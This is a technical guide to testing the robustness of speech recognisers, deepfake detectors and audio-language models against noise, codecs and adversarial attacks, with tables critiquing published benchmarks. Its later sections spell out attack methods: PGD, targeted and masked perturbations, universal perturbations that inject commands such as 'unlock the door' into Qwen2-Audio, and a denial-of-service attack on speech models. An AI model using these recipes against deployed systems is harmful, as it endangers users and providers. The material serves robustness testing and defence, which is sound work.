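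A filter's severity depends mainly on its cutoff frequency. A traditional telephone line passes about 300 to 3,400 Hz, which keeps the main resonances of the vowels but loses much of the difference between "s" and "f". A high-pass filter keeps that difference but, as its cutoff rises, removes the voice's fundamental frequency and then the lower resonances that distinguish one vowel from another.

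Two common measures of reverberation are *RT60*, the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB, and the *direct-to-reverberant ratio*, which compares the energy arriving straight from the speaker with the energy reflected off the walls. With an RT60 of 0.6 seconds, sound fades by 10 dB every tenth of a second, so a consonant that is 15 dB weaker than the preceding vowel and comes a tenth of a second after it stops can be masked by the vowel's reverberation. Reverberation also fills the short silence before a "p" or "t". Moving the microphone closer to the speaker raises the direct-to-reverberant ratio without changing the RT60, so a report should give both.

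### Changes that the equation leaves out

*Clipping* occurs when a signal exceeds the range the equipment can represent. Every sample beyond the limit takes the limit's value. Loud vowels lose their peaks, and the flattened waveform contains energy at frequencies absent from the original speech. Testers can measure severity as the share of samples at the limit, or as the limit relative to the original peak.

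*Quantisation* rounds each sample to one of $2^b$ levels, where $b$ is the number of bits. For a range of −1 to 1, the step is $2/2^b$. Removing one bit doubles the step and lowers the SNR by about 6 dB. At 4 bits the step is 0.125, so every sample with a magnitude below 0.0625 rounds to zero. Speech with a level of 0.1 would lose most of its quiet consonants.

*Dynamic-range compression* narrows the gap between loud and quiet sounds. At a ratio of 4, a sound 12 dB above the threshold comes out 3 dB above it. Stressed syllables stand out less, and if the device turns the result back up, the background in the pauses gets louder. Severity depends on the threshold, the ratio, and how fast the gain falls and recovers. Sedaghati and colleagues include ratios from 2 to 8 in their watermark benchmark.

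*Lossy codecs* reduce the size of audio data by discarding detail. MP3 allows larger errors in frequency bands where louder sound should mask them. Speech codecs such as AMR, used in mobile telephony, represent sound with a simple model of the vocal tract, and the narrow-band versions remove everything above 4 kHz. A *neural codec* converts speech to a short code with one neural network and generates a new waveform from the code with another. Bitrate, in kilobits per second (kbps), is the severity parameter for all of them. Uncompressed 16-bit speech at 16 kHz takes 256 kbps, while the neural codec EnCodec can run at 1.5 kbps. Its output may preserve the words, but some of the fine detail in the waveform was not in the original recording.

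*Packet loss* deletes short pieces of a call, and the receiver fills the gaps with silence or a guess from the surrounding sound. The severity depends on how the losses are grouped as well as on the loss rate. A ten-second call sent in 20-millisecond packets has 500 packets, so a 5% loss rate removes 25. If the losses are scattered, each gap may remove the burst of a "t", but 25 in a row remove half a second, which is long enough for a word or two. A tester therefore needs to set both the loss rate and the average length of a run of lost packets.

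Playing a recording faster raises its pitch, but software can change speed and pitch separately. Time stretching alters the durations that help distinguish long and short vowels. Pitch shifting alters intonation, word meaning in tone languages and the apparent identity of the speaker. The parameters are the speed factor for time stretching and the number of semitones for pitch shifting, where one semitone changes the frequency by about 6%.

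*Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) describes a broad test that applies 18 corruptions to ten deepfake detectors.

| Corruption | Parameter | Range | Harsher end |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise, background noise, music | SNR | 5 to 40 dB | 5 dB |
| Low-pass filter | Cutoff ratio | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 |
| High-pass filter | Cutoff ratio | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
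| Echo | Delay | 0.1 to 0.9 s | Not clear from delay alone |
| Inserted silence | Share of the recording | 10 to 50% | 50% |
| Quantisation | Bits per sample | 2 to 10 | 2 |
| MP3 | Bitrate | 8 to 40 kbps | 8 kbps |
| Opus, a codec for calls and streaming | Bitrate | 16 to 256 kbps | 16 kbps |
| EnCodec | Bitrate | 1.5 to 24 kbps | 1.5 kbps |
| Time stretch | Speed factor | 0.7 to 1.5 | Either |
| Pitch shift | Semitones | −2 to 2 | Either |

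Two of these parameters would be hard for another tester to reproduce. Recreating an echo requires its loudness as well as its delay. In a 16 kHz recording, a cutoff ratio of 0.5 could mean 8 kHz, if it is a fraction of the sampling rate, or 4 kHz, if it is a fraction of the highest frequency the file can hold, so a report should give cutoffs in hertz.

### Severity ladders

Testers can't infer much about how a system will perform at one noise level from its results at another. They therefore use a *severity ladder*, processing the same recordings at a series of levels, from noise that barely affects the system to noise that makes it almost useless. *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (Sen, Luqman and Chattopadhyay, 2025) used nine levels, from 35 dB down to −5 dB in steps of 5 dB. Each recording should keep the same stretch of noise at every level, so that only the loudness changes.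 The tester can then report a limit, for example that WER rises by less than five points down to 12 dB.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RSA-Bench*, made a ladder from the number of noise sources. They mixed one to four sounds from a pasture, extreme weather, a classroom or the outdoors into speech, and tested 11 audio-language models on six tasks. One was Qwen3-Omni, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its WER outdoors changed as follows:

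| Noise sources | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 1.7% | 5.7% | 48.4% | 259.6% | 557.2% |

Qwen3-Omni was the best of the 11 models at this task with one source but the worst with four, so someone who had tested with only one source would have recommended it for outdoor use. Zhang and colleagues report that under heavy noise, models sometimes discussed the recording instead of transcribing it, and sometimes repeated one word again and again. Both errors produce many insertions.

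The paper is less clear about how loud the noise was at each level. One equation scales each sound to the level of the speech, which gives SNRs of about 0, −3, −5 and −6 dB for one to four sources if the sounds are uncorrelated. But the text fixes the scaling factor at 1, which would leave each sound as loud as its original recording. In that case, the classroom may have been easy simply because clocks and keyboards are quiet. The mixing step also clips samples outside −1 to 1, so extra sources may have added distortion as well as noise.

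Zhang and colleagues attribute the high error rates outdoors to sounds that resemble human voices, such as children playing. This is plausible, but the outdoor scene also includes birds, a stream and footsteps. Testing each sound alone at the same SNR would show whether the voice-like sounds cause more errors than the others.

### Comparing unlike corruptions

A severity ladder ranks the levels of a single type of corruption. Comparing noise with a codec or a change of speed requires a common scale, and SNR can't provide one. Sedaghati and colleagues measured both SNR and ViSQOL, which estimates listening quality, for three perturbations. The table's third column, calculated from the SNR, gives the power of the difference between the original and altered recordings as a share of the speech power.

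| Perturbation | SNR | Power of the difference | ViSQOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of an M109, an armoured vehicle | 10.0 dB | 10% | 3.19 |
| EnCodec at 1.5 kbps | 1.15 dB | 77% | 3.31 |
| Time stretch to 0.9 of the speed | −1.55 dB | 143% | 3.59 |

The SNR order is the reverse of the ViSQOL order. By SNR, slowing the speech slightly is far worse than adding the noise of an armoured vehicle. Slowing the speech misaligns it with the original, which lowers the SNR just as a harmless delay does. ViSQOL avoids most of this problem by aligning the recordings first. Three perturbations are too few to show how often such reversals happen, but they are enough to rule out SNR as a general ranking.

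ViSQOL is a better common scale for listening quality, though it does not measure how much a corruption harms the system. Li and colleagues mostly confined their analysis to audio that scored at least 3. With music at an SNR of 5 dB, the score was still above 3 and seven of the ten detectors held up well. With an echo, the score stayed above 4 at every delay, yet a delay of a tenth of a second reduced the accuracy of a detector built on the speech model Wav2Vec2 from 98.7% to 55.8%. A similar detector built on HuBERT fell from 99.3% to 82.3%. A report should therefore give both quality and error rate for each condition.

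The ten detectors were generally more robust to noise than to edits and compression. Pitch shifts and speed changes seriously impaired detection with little loss of audio quality, and neural codecs were especially harmful. No detector was robust to every kind of edit. All the synthetic speech imitated recordings of a single English reader, which helps isolate the effect of each corruption but leaves the detectors' performance on other voices untested.

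The accuracies may also be optimistic. Li and colleagues calculate accuracy at the *equal error rate* (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal. Researchers usually find a new threshold for each test condition. A deployed detector keeps its old threshold, so noise that shifts every score in one direction could cause many more errors of one kind. Sedaghati and colleagues chose their threshold on validation data and kept it fixed for later tests, which is closer to actual use.

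### Combining corruptions, and the order of the steps

Real recordings usually have more than one kind of corruption. On a phone call, speech passes through the room, picks up noise, goes through the microphone's filter and gain control, and then through a codec and a network. A simulation should apply these steps in the same order, because changing the order changes the result for most pairs of steps, though not for two fixed filters. For example, suppose a speech sample of 0.9 and a noise sample of 0.3 are added in a device that clips at 1. If the device clips the sum and then halves the volume, the output is 0.5. If it halves the volume first, nothing clips and the output is 0.6.

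Noise in the caller's room reverberates and goes through the codec with the speech, while noise added after decoding does neither. The order also affects the SNR. If noise is added to speech that has already reverberated, the tester should measure the noise level against the reverberant speech $h*x$, because that is the speech that reaches the microphone.

*Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing* (Lysikova, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) tests nine detectors on real and synthetic Russian speech, applying reverberation and noise first and a codec last. The table gives the paper's EERs for three of the nine.

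| Condition | TCM-ADD | Arena-1B | Res2TCNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14.3% | 18.8% | 37.3% |
| Noise | 29.2% | 44.6% | 33.0% |
| Noise, then AMR | 47.6% | 26.4% | 28.6% |
| Reverberation | 45.6% | 48.2% | 33.2% |
| Reverberation and noise | 51.1% | 48.6% | 32.4% |
| Reverberation and noise, then MP3 | 51.0% | 48.7% | 33.2% |

Of the nine detectors, TCM-ADD was the best on clean speech but no better than guessing under reverberation and noise. Res2TCNGuard, the worst on clean speech, was the best under reverberation and noise, whether or not a codec was applied afterwards. It was still wrong about a third of the time, which is too often for it to be fit for use.

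The effect of a combination can't be predicted from its parts. When AMR followed the noise, TCM-ADD's EER rose by 18 points and Arena-1B's fell by 18. Lysikova and colleagues drew a separate set of 3,000 recordings for each degraded condition, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons down a column. The difference in recordings probably explains why Res2TCNGuard seems to improve when noise is added. It doesn't explain well why TCM-ADD and Arena-1B moved in opposite directions, since an easier or harder set should affect both in much the same way.

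Some odd results suggest that part of the damage came from the processing around a corruption. A detector called SLS had an EER of 22.1% on clean speech and between about 46% and 53% in every degraded condition, including MP3 alone. Li and colleagues report that detection stayed poor with Opus at 256 kbps, the same bitrate as uncompressed speech at 16 kHz. Resampling or a change in volume or file format might be responsible. A tester can check by running clean files through the entire chain with the corruption switched off and seeing whether the errors remain, which would mean that the corruption didn't cause them.

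### Simulated and recorded conditions

Mixing recorded noise with clean speech only simulates speech in a noisy place. The simulation leaves out the *Lombard effect*, in which people in noisy places speak louder and change their pitch and timing. It also leaves out speakers who turn away from the microphone and phones whose noise suppression reacts to both the voice and the background. However, it provides an exact clean copy of every recording and lets the tester change one parameter at a time.

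Playing clean speech through a loudspeaker in a real room falls between simulation and real recording. The transcript stays correct and the room and microphone are real, but the talker still isn't reacting to the noise. When the budget is limited, it seems sensible to use simulation to find the conditions that cause trouble, then collect a smaller set of real recordings under those conditions.

*Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026) tested five versions of Whisper on 1,600 pairs of clean and reverberant recordings. Goswami made each reverberant recording by filtering the clean one with a single room's impulse response, added no noise, and balanced the set across reverberation times (RT60) where these were available. The paper calls the impulse responses "real" and "measured" in some places and "simulated" in another, so it is unclear how closely they represent actual rooms.

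| Whisper version | Reported rise in WER | Rise in character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 15.50 points | 3.80 points |
| Base | 11.44 points | 1.80 points |
| Small | 7.44 points | 0.99 points |
| Medium | 5.94 points | 0.48 points |
| Large-v3 | 2.31 points | 1.44 points |

Goswami concludes that larger models are less sensitive to reverberation. Measured by character error rate, this holds only up to the medium version, and large-v3 lost more accuracy than either the small or the medium version.

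The WER figures are doubtful. Large-v3 has a reported WER of 29.0% on clean speech but a character error rate of only 3.1%. All ten WERs in the paper, clean and reverberant, are whole multiples of 1/1,600, allowing for rounding. The figures are probably the share of recordings with at least one error. If so, large-v3 made mistakes in only 37 more recordings with reverberation than without, but some of the mistakes must have been long. Anyone choosing a model for a reverberant room should first recompute the WER from the transcripts.

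### Common mistakes in test design

Many corruption tests use only white noise, because adding it takes one line of code. These tests measure something real, but white noise is a steady hiss, unlike a passing train or a second voice. A useful minimum would be one steady noise, one with sudden sounds and one with speech, all at the same SNRs, plus the codecs and rooms the system will encounter in use.

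Testing with the noises used in training makes a system look better than it is. Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, measured this with one-second spoken commands at 5 dB. These were the lowest error rates they obtained from models that take spectrograms as input:

| Test noise | Training with noise | Training on clean speech |
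|---|---|---|
| The training noises | 4.8% | 13.2% |
| New noises of the same kinds | 5.5% | 15.0% |
| MUSAN, a public collection of music, speech and noise | 6.1% | 12.5% |

MUSAN was the easiest of the three for models trained on clean speech, so its sounds are not inherently harder. It was the hardest for models trained with noise, presumably because it was the least familiar. Training with noise still more than halved the error rate on MUSAN, but testing on the training noises would have overstated the benefit. Sen and colleagues drew their training and test noise from the same collection and describe no separation between the two. They report that training with noise improved EER by 10 to 15 points at 10 to 0 dB, but this improvement may come partly from familiarity with the test noise.

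Averages can hide a severe failure. Zhang and colleagues report WERs for Qwen3-Omni and for Qwen-Omni-Turbo, another Alibaba model, with three noise sources in each scene. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Pasture | Weather | Classroom | Outdoors | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 10.6% | 43.2% | 4.8% | 259.6% | 79.5% | 26.9% |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 40.7% | 46.5% | 26.3% | 61.5% | 43.8% | 43.6% |

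Qwen-Omni-Turbo has the better mean and Qwen3-Omni the better median, but a buyer couldn't learn from either figure that Qwen3-Omni is better in three scenes and useless in the fourth. Speech Robust Bench, by Shah and colleagues, weights conditions by difficulty, but this still produces an average. A report should give the result for every condition, or at least for the worst one.

A few bad transcripts can also dominate the WER within a single condition. Suppose a model transcribes 95 of 100 ten-word recordings perfectly and repeats a word 500 times in each of the other five. Its WER is about 250%, although most users would see no errors. Reporting the share of recordings with a WER above 100% distinguishes this case from one in which every transcript is bad.

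A system that barely works on clean audio can look robust because it has little accuracy to lose. One detector tested by Sedaghati and colleagues had an AUROC of 57.1% on unperturbed recordings. The AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen marked recording higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 50% is equivalent to guessing. Noise, time stretching and EnCodec reduced the AUROC to an average of 51.3%, a drop of 5.8 points that removed most of the detector's 7.1-point advantage over guessing.

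Finally, a corruption can remove information the task needs, and then no improvement to the system would help. For example, replacing half of a recording with silence may delete the words a recogniser is supposed to transcribe. A tester can ask a few people to transcribe recordings at the harshest level and drop that level if they can't.

Tasks require different amounts of information from the audio, which complicates another conclusion from Zhang and colleagues, that noise harms reasoning more than perception. With four sources outdoors, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy at spoken arithmetic fell from 91% to 5%, while its score for recognising a speaker's gender fell only from 95.9% to 88.9%. But its score for answering questions about a spoken passage, which they also class as reasoning, fell only from 81.0% to 73.5%. Mishearing one digit is enough to make an arithmetic answer wrong, whereas the speaker's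 gender can be recognised from any part of the speech. Some of the passage questions also test general knowledge, such as whose English Bible Luther's translation influenced. Replacing the passage with silence would show how many questions the model can answer without hearing it.

A corruption can make it unclear which answer a deepfake detector should give. When genuine speech passes through a neural codec, a neural network generates the output waveform. The person really said the words, but a detector that looks for signs of machine generation could justifiably flag the recording. Testers should decide beforehand which answer they will count as correct, and report errors on genuine and synthetic speech separately.

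## Testing with full access to the model

A white-box test requires the model's parameters, the code that runs it and software that computes gradients. Developers have all three for their own systems, and anyone can get them for an open model such as Whisper. A developer should run the test even if its system is closed, because an attacker with less information should do no better than one with full access.

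### Why a faint calculated sound can do what loud noise cannot

The simplest detector is a linear classifier. It multiplies each of the $d$ samples in a recording by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant, and answers yes if the score $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ is positive. The recordings that score exactly zero form a flat boundary. A recording with a positive score lies at a distance

$$D=\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2}$$

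from that boundary. The shortest perturbation that reaches it goes straight towards it, so it is a scaled copy of $-w$ and has length $D$.

White noise has no preferred direction, and only the part of it that lies along $w$ changes the score. If each noise sample has standard deviation $\sigma$, that part is a single normal random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however long the recording is. The noise therefore pushes the recording across the boundary with probability $\Phi(-D/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal number falls below $z$. If $\sigma=D$, this probability is about 16%.

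The noise as a whole is much longer than $D$, because the squares of its $d$ samples add up to about $\sigma^2 d$, which gives a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. So white noise $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the best perturbation still fails to cross the boundary 84% of the time. A ten-second recording has 160,000 samples, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 400 and the gap is $20\log_{10}400$, or about 52 dB.

If speech has a level of 0.1 and a length of 40, and $D$ is 0.1, an attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.1, which gives an SNR of 52 dB. If all the weights have the same magnitude, each sample changes by 0.00025, about eight steps of a 16-bit file. White noise has to be as loud as the speech to cross the boundary even 16% of the time. With white noise at an SNR of 20 dB, the boundary is ten standard deviations away, and the chance of crossing it is about $10^{-23}$. The calculated perturbation can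 be much quieter because all its samples push the score in the same direction, while about half the noise samples push it each way and their effects nearly cancel out.

### How errors in noise relate to errors nearby

The same formula also converts an error rate into a distance. If a linear classifier makes errors on a fraction $\mu$ of noisy copies of a recording, the boundary is at a distance of $D=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ from the recording. An error rate of 1% gives $D=2.33\sigma$. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compared this prediction with the distance to the nearest error that a gradient attack could find in several image classifiers. The two distances were close for most test images, even though the boundary of a neural network is not flat.

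In one of their examples, they added noise with $\sigma=0.08$ and a total length of 31.4 to a picture of a panda. These figures imply that the picture has about 154,000 values, roughly as many as a ten-second recording. The classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest "poodle" would be 0.246 from the original picture, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so counting only one kind of error in noise can badly overestimate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

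A theorem about Gaussian noise makes it unnecessary to assume a flat boundary. It shows that, among all sets of errors with the same error rate in the noise, those with a flat boundary are farthest from a typical noisy sample. So for any system with an error rate $\mu$ below one half, at least half of the noisy recordings lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The table applies this bound to ten-second recordings.

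| Error rate in white noise | Distance to an error, at most | Fainter than the noise by at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 49.9 dB |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 44.7 dB |
| One in a million | 4.75σ | 38.5 dB |
| One in a billion | 6.00σ | 36.5 dB |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a billion would be a huge improvement in a noise test, but would move this limit by only about 8 dB. A recogniser can therefore do very well in random noise and still be vulnerable to a very faint attack. However, the theorem concerns distance from the noisy recording and does not directly limit the distance from the clean one.

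An attacker with a limited choice of directions can also succeed with a quiet perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) considers an attacker who can use only $m$ randomly chosen dimensions out of $d$. For a linear classifier and a reasonably large $m$, the shortest successful perturbation has a length of about $D\sqrt{d/m}$. With 1% of the dimensions, it is ten times as long as the shortest one that uses all of them. In the example above, this lowers the SNR from 52 to 32 dB, at which the perturbation is still quiet.

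Fawzi and colleagues extend the result to gently curved boundaries. For noise in a single random direction and 160,000 samples, their proof requires that a ball of radius at least 800,000 times $D$ fit against the boundary at every point, on both sides. This condition is very strict, but the result may still hold where it isn't met. They report that deep image classifiers matched the predictions closely.

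These calculations have limits for audio. Real noise is seldom white, and noise that concentrates its power in the directions the model is sensitive to can cause errors at a much lower level. If the noise occupies only 1% of the dimensions, including the direction of $w$, the gap shrinks from 52 to 32 dB. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi et al., 2018) extends the analysis to several other kinds of noise, including Gaussian noise with correlated samples. A recogniser also produces a whole transcript instead of a yes or no, so a tester who wants to use the theorem must first define an error, for example as any transcript with at least one wrong word.

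### Projected gradient descent

A neural network has no single vector $w$ that points to the nearest error, but its gradient gives the best direction for a small step. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many such steps and keeps the perturbation within its budget. For an untargeted attack on a recogniser $f$, it tries to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)$$

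where $y$ is the correct transcript and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model gives $y$ a low probability. The attack goes as follows:

1. Start with $\delta$ at zero or with a little random noise.
2. Run the model on $x+\delta$ and compute the loss.
3. Work backwards through the model, including the spectrogram stage, to find how a small change in each sample would affect the loss. For a ten-second recording this gradient $g$ has 160,000 numbers.
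4. Take a step of length $\alpha$ in that direction: $\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\,g/\|g\|_2$.
5. If $\delta$ is now longer than $\epsilon$, multiply it by $\epsilon/\|\delta\|_2$. This is the projection.
6. Repeat from step 2.

For ten seconds of speech at a level of 0.1, a 40 dB limit gives $\epsilon=0.4$, which corresponds to a perturbation level of 0.001. If a step raises that level to 0.0016, the perturbation's length becomes 0.64, and the projection multiplies each of its samples by 0.4/0.64, or 0.625. This makes the perturbation about 4 dB quieter without changing its shape.

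Some testers instead limit the largest change to any one sample. The step then uses only the sign of each number in the gradient, and the projection clips each sample of $\delta$ separately. This limit allows a steady hiss but no loud click, while a limit on the total length of the vector $\delta$ allows either.

The loss is only a stand-in for the result the tester cares about. For a model like Whisper, software usually computes the loss by giving the model the correct preceding words, while in normal use the model relies on its own earlier guesses. A tester should therefore save the attacked recording as an ordinary audio file, load it again and transcribe it with the normal settings. Saving also rounds the samples and clips any that exceed the permitted range, which might destroy a very faint perturbation.

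### The Whisper study of 2022

*There is more than one kind of robustness* ran PGD for 200 steps on each of 75 English recordings. With the medium version, a typical recording took about two minutes on one data-centre graphics processor. The table gives the WER of the multilingual versions.

| Whisper version | Clean | White noise at 0 dB | PGD at 40 dB | PGD at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
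| Base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

In every row, PGD at 40 dB did slightly more damage than white noise as loud as the speech, although the noise had 10,000 times the power. This gap in power is about as large as the gaps in the table for Gaussian noise. The match may be partly luck, since WER counts errors word by word and the theorem concerns a single yes-or-no failure.

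The attacks altered audio files and did not have to work after being played through the air. They also needed time to calculate a new perturbation for each recording, so this result does not show that someone could do the same to live speech.

### Targeted attacks

To obtain a particular transcript $y_t$, the attacker minimises the loss on $y_t$ instead of maximising the loss on $y$. This is much harder, because every word has to be right. The Whisper study used a version of the method of Carlini and Wagner:

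$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),y_t\big)+c\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the perturbation's largest sample, and the second term favours quiet perturbations. The attack starts with a high limit, which gives an average SNR of about 15 dB. Whenever Whisper outputs the target sentence, the attack multiplies the limit by 0.7, lowering it by 3.1 dB. It runs for up to 2,000 steps, which takes about 25 minutes per recording for the medium version.

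The standard form of this attack worked poorly on Whisper because the first token of the target text was especially hard to change. Doubling that token's weight in the loss solved most of the problem. A tester who had tried only the standard form might have wrongly concluded that Whisper was robust to targeted attacks.

With the change, the attack produced the exact target on 9 to 17 of the 17 recordings, depending on the version of Whisper. However, the study's rule for a successful attack requires an SNR above 30 dB, and the reported average SNRs for successful attacks on the medium and large multilingual versions are only 29.5 and 26.6 dB, so some of these attacks must have been louder than the rule allows.

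A target can do harm even if it differs only slightly from the real sentence. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, a set of reference results from a platform for testing attacks and defences, includes targets that reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a few key words, such as "good" to "bad". On 100 recordings, DeepSpeech 2's transcripts contradicted the original sentence in 5% of cases without an attack, 53% with PGD at 40 dB and 95% with PGD at 30 dB.

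### Hiding the perturbation under the speech

To use auditory masking, the attack of Qin and colleagues first estimates how loud a sound could be in each frame $t$ and frequency band $k$ before the speech stopped hiding it. If $\theta_x(t,k)$ is this threshold and $P_\delta(t,k)$ is the power of the perturbation, the attacker can minimise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),y_t\big)+\alpha\sum_{t,k}\max\big(0,\;P_\delta(t,k)-\theta_x(t,k)\big)$$

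The second term is zero wherever the speech covers the perturbation. The attack first finds any perturbation that produces the target, then adjusts $\alpha$ to push as much of it as possible below the threshold while still producing the target.

A perturbation hidden in this way can have a low SNR, so a test that allows only perturbations with an SNR above 40 dB would exclude it. For this kind of attack, the tester should use the masking threshold to set the budget, check it with listeners, and report the SNR only for information.

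### One perturbation for many recordings

For a universal attack, the tester averages the loss over a set of training recordings and adjusts one $\delta$ for all of them. The Whisper study used this method against the small classifier that identifies the language early in the multilingual models. It fitted one 30-second perturbation to 70 sentences in seven languages so that Whisper would identify them all as Serbian. On other sentences, at nearly 40 dB, misleading the classifier in this way disrupted the later transcription and raised the medium model's WER by 20 to 40 points. An utterance-specific version needed only 30 steps at 45 dB and pushed WER above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which were rare in Whisper's training data.

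Audio-language models offer a similar weak point. They often combine a published audio encoder, which turns sound into a sequence of vectors, with a language model that outsiders can't inspect. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, attacked Qwen2-Audio using gradients from its encoder alone. They synthesised a recording of a target phrase, passed it through the encoder and kept the resulting vectors $B_1,\dots,B_L$. They then looked for one perturbation that would make the vectors $A_1,\dots,A_L$ of any perturbed recording point in the same directions:

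$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\left(1-\frac{A_t\cdot B_t}{\|A_t\|_2\,\|B_t\|_2}\right)$$

The fitting took 30,000 steps, about an hour at the speed Ziv and colleagues measured. On three sets of unfamiliar recordings, the average attack success rate was 92.6% for "unlock the door", 91.5% for "I will delete your data" and 72.8% for a wake phrase. Ignoring the language model also halved the memory needed and made each step 3.7 times as fast.

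The perturbation may be less subtle than Ziv and colleagues suggest. They allow each sample to change by up to 0.02, so if the speech has a level of 0.1, the SNR could be as low as 14 dB. They support their claim with a spectrogram, which is weaker evidence than a listening test.

The control is also weak. Random noise never produced a target phrase, but nobody would expect it to produce an exact sentence by chance. A better control would add the synthesised phrase itself, turned down to the same limit as the perturbation. If the model responded to that in the same way, the calculated perturbation might be little more than a quiet spoken command.

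### Perturbing features instead of samples

An attacker can also change a description of the speech and generate new sound from it. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, used one network, $E$, to turn the recording into a sequence of feature vectors and another, the vocoder $V$, to turn the altered features back into a waveform:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=V\big(E(x)+\delta\big),\qquad \frac{\|\delta\|}{\|E(x)\|}\le 0.1$$

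PGD needs gradients through the recogniser and the vocoder, but otherwise works as before. The budget limits the change in the features to 10% of their size. SNR would be misleading here, because a vocoder produces a somewhat different waveform even when $\delta$ is zero. The loss therefore also penalises excess high-frequency energy and features that jump from frame to frame.

With full access to the small version of Whisper, 50 steps of the feature attack raised WER from 4.75% to 75.4%. Ordinary PGD with the same number of steps reached 61.1%, and two iterative gradient attacks that use momentum reached 77.7% and 78.8%. The feature attack was no stronger than the best waveform attacks in this white-box comparison, but it had an advantage against defended systems and against models other than the one used to calculate the perturbation.

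Liao and colleagues ran two controls that every feature attack needs. When they left the attack out of the loss and only regenerated the speech, WER was 6.6%, so the vocoder explains only about two points of the increase. When people transcribed the attacked recordings, their WER was 5.47%, so the speech was still intelligible. Ten listeners also compared clean and attacked clips and found 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. This is good evidence that the changes were small, though listeners did notice a difference in about one pair in seven.

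### Making a model talk until something stops it

WER cannot measure an attack that leaves the words unchanged but wastes the provider's computing time. *Never Stop Speaking* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack on speech language models, which answer spoken questions in speech. The attack made the models continue until they reached a limit of 1,024 tokens, the units in which they produce sound. This meets Vassilev and colleagues' strict definition of denial of service.

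A model stops when it produces an end token. Cheng and colleagues mainly penalise this token's score, with more weight on later steps, where the model is more likely to stop. Three other loss terms raise the scores of the most likely tokens, favour long answers and keep the encoder's description of the speech close to the original.

The number of tokens is a whole number and so has no gradient. To get around this, the length term uses an expected length, where $p_t$ is the probability of stopping at step $t$:

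$$\mathbb{E}[L]=\sum_{t=1}^{N}t\,p_t\prod_{i=1}^{t-1}(1-p_i)$$

The printed formula omits the case where the model reaches step $N$ without stopping. If every $p_t$ is close to zero, the sum is close to zero, although the real length is $N$. Adding $N\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)$ would fix this. The omission may help explain why removing the length term lowered the attack success rate only from 84% to 79%.

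The attack ran PGD for 200 iterations on each recording and changed no sample by more than 0.0001, about three quantization steps in a 16-bit file. For speech at a level of 0.1, the SNR is therefore at least 60 dB. Cheng and colleagues also left the recording unchanged during pauses, where a hiss would be easiest to hear.

| Model | Clean recording | Random noise | Attack | Reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
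| LFM2.5-Audio | 198 tokens | 206 tokens | 942 tokens | 87% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 214 tokens | 211 tokens | 920 tokens | 84% |

The extra output was mostly silence, and the wording of the answers changed little. The effect on memory was small. The text gives Fun-Audio-Chat's memory use as 17.26 GB for clean recordings and 21.93 GB under attack, but the results table gives 20.26 GB for clean recordings, which makes the increase about 8%. The longer running time is a more serious problem. A tester should record output length and processing time as well as WER, and state the limit on output length, because that limit caps the damage the attack can do.

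### How a weak attack flatters a model

A failed attack does not prove robustness, and the simplest reason for failure is that the attack ran for too few steps. In Armory's results for a targeted, psychoacoustically hidden attack on DeepSpeech 2, raising the iteration limit from 100 to 200 and then 400 lowered the WER, measured against the attacker's target transcript, from 0.63 to 0.20 and then 0.11.

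Armory almost certainly measured this WER against the attacker's target, so a low score means that the attack succeeded. Armory does not say so directly, but its footnote singles out the targeted PGD results as measured against the true transcript, which implies that the other targeted results were not. The score also falls as the attack runs for more iterations, which makes sense only if a low score means success. A tester who stopped at 100 iterations would have reported a WER of 63% against the target, when another 300 iterations reduced it to 11%. To avoid confusion, a report on a targeted attack should give the WER against both the target and the true transcript.

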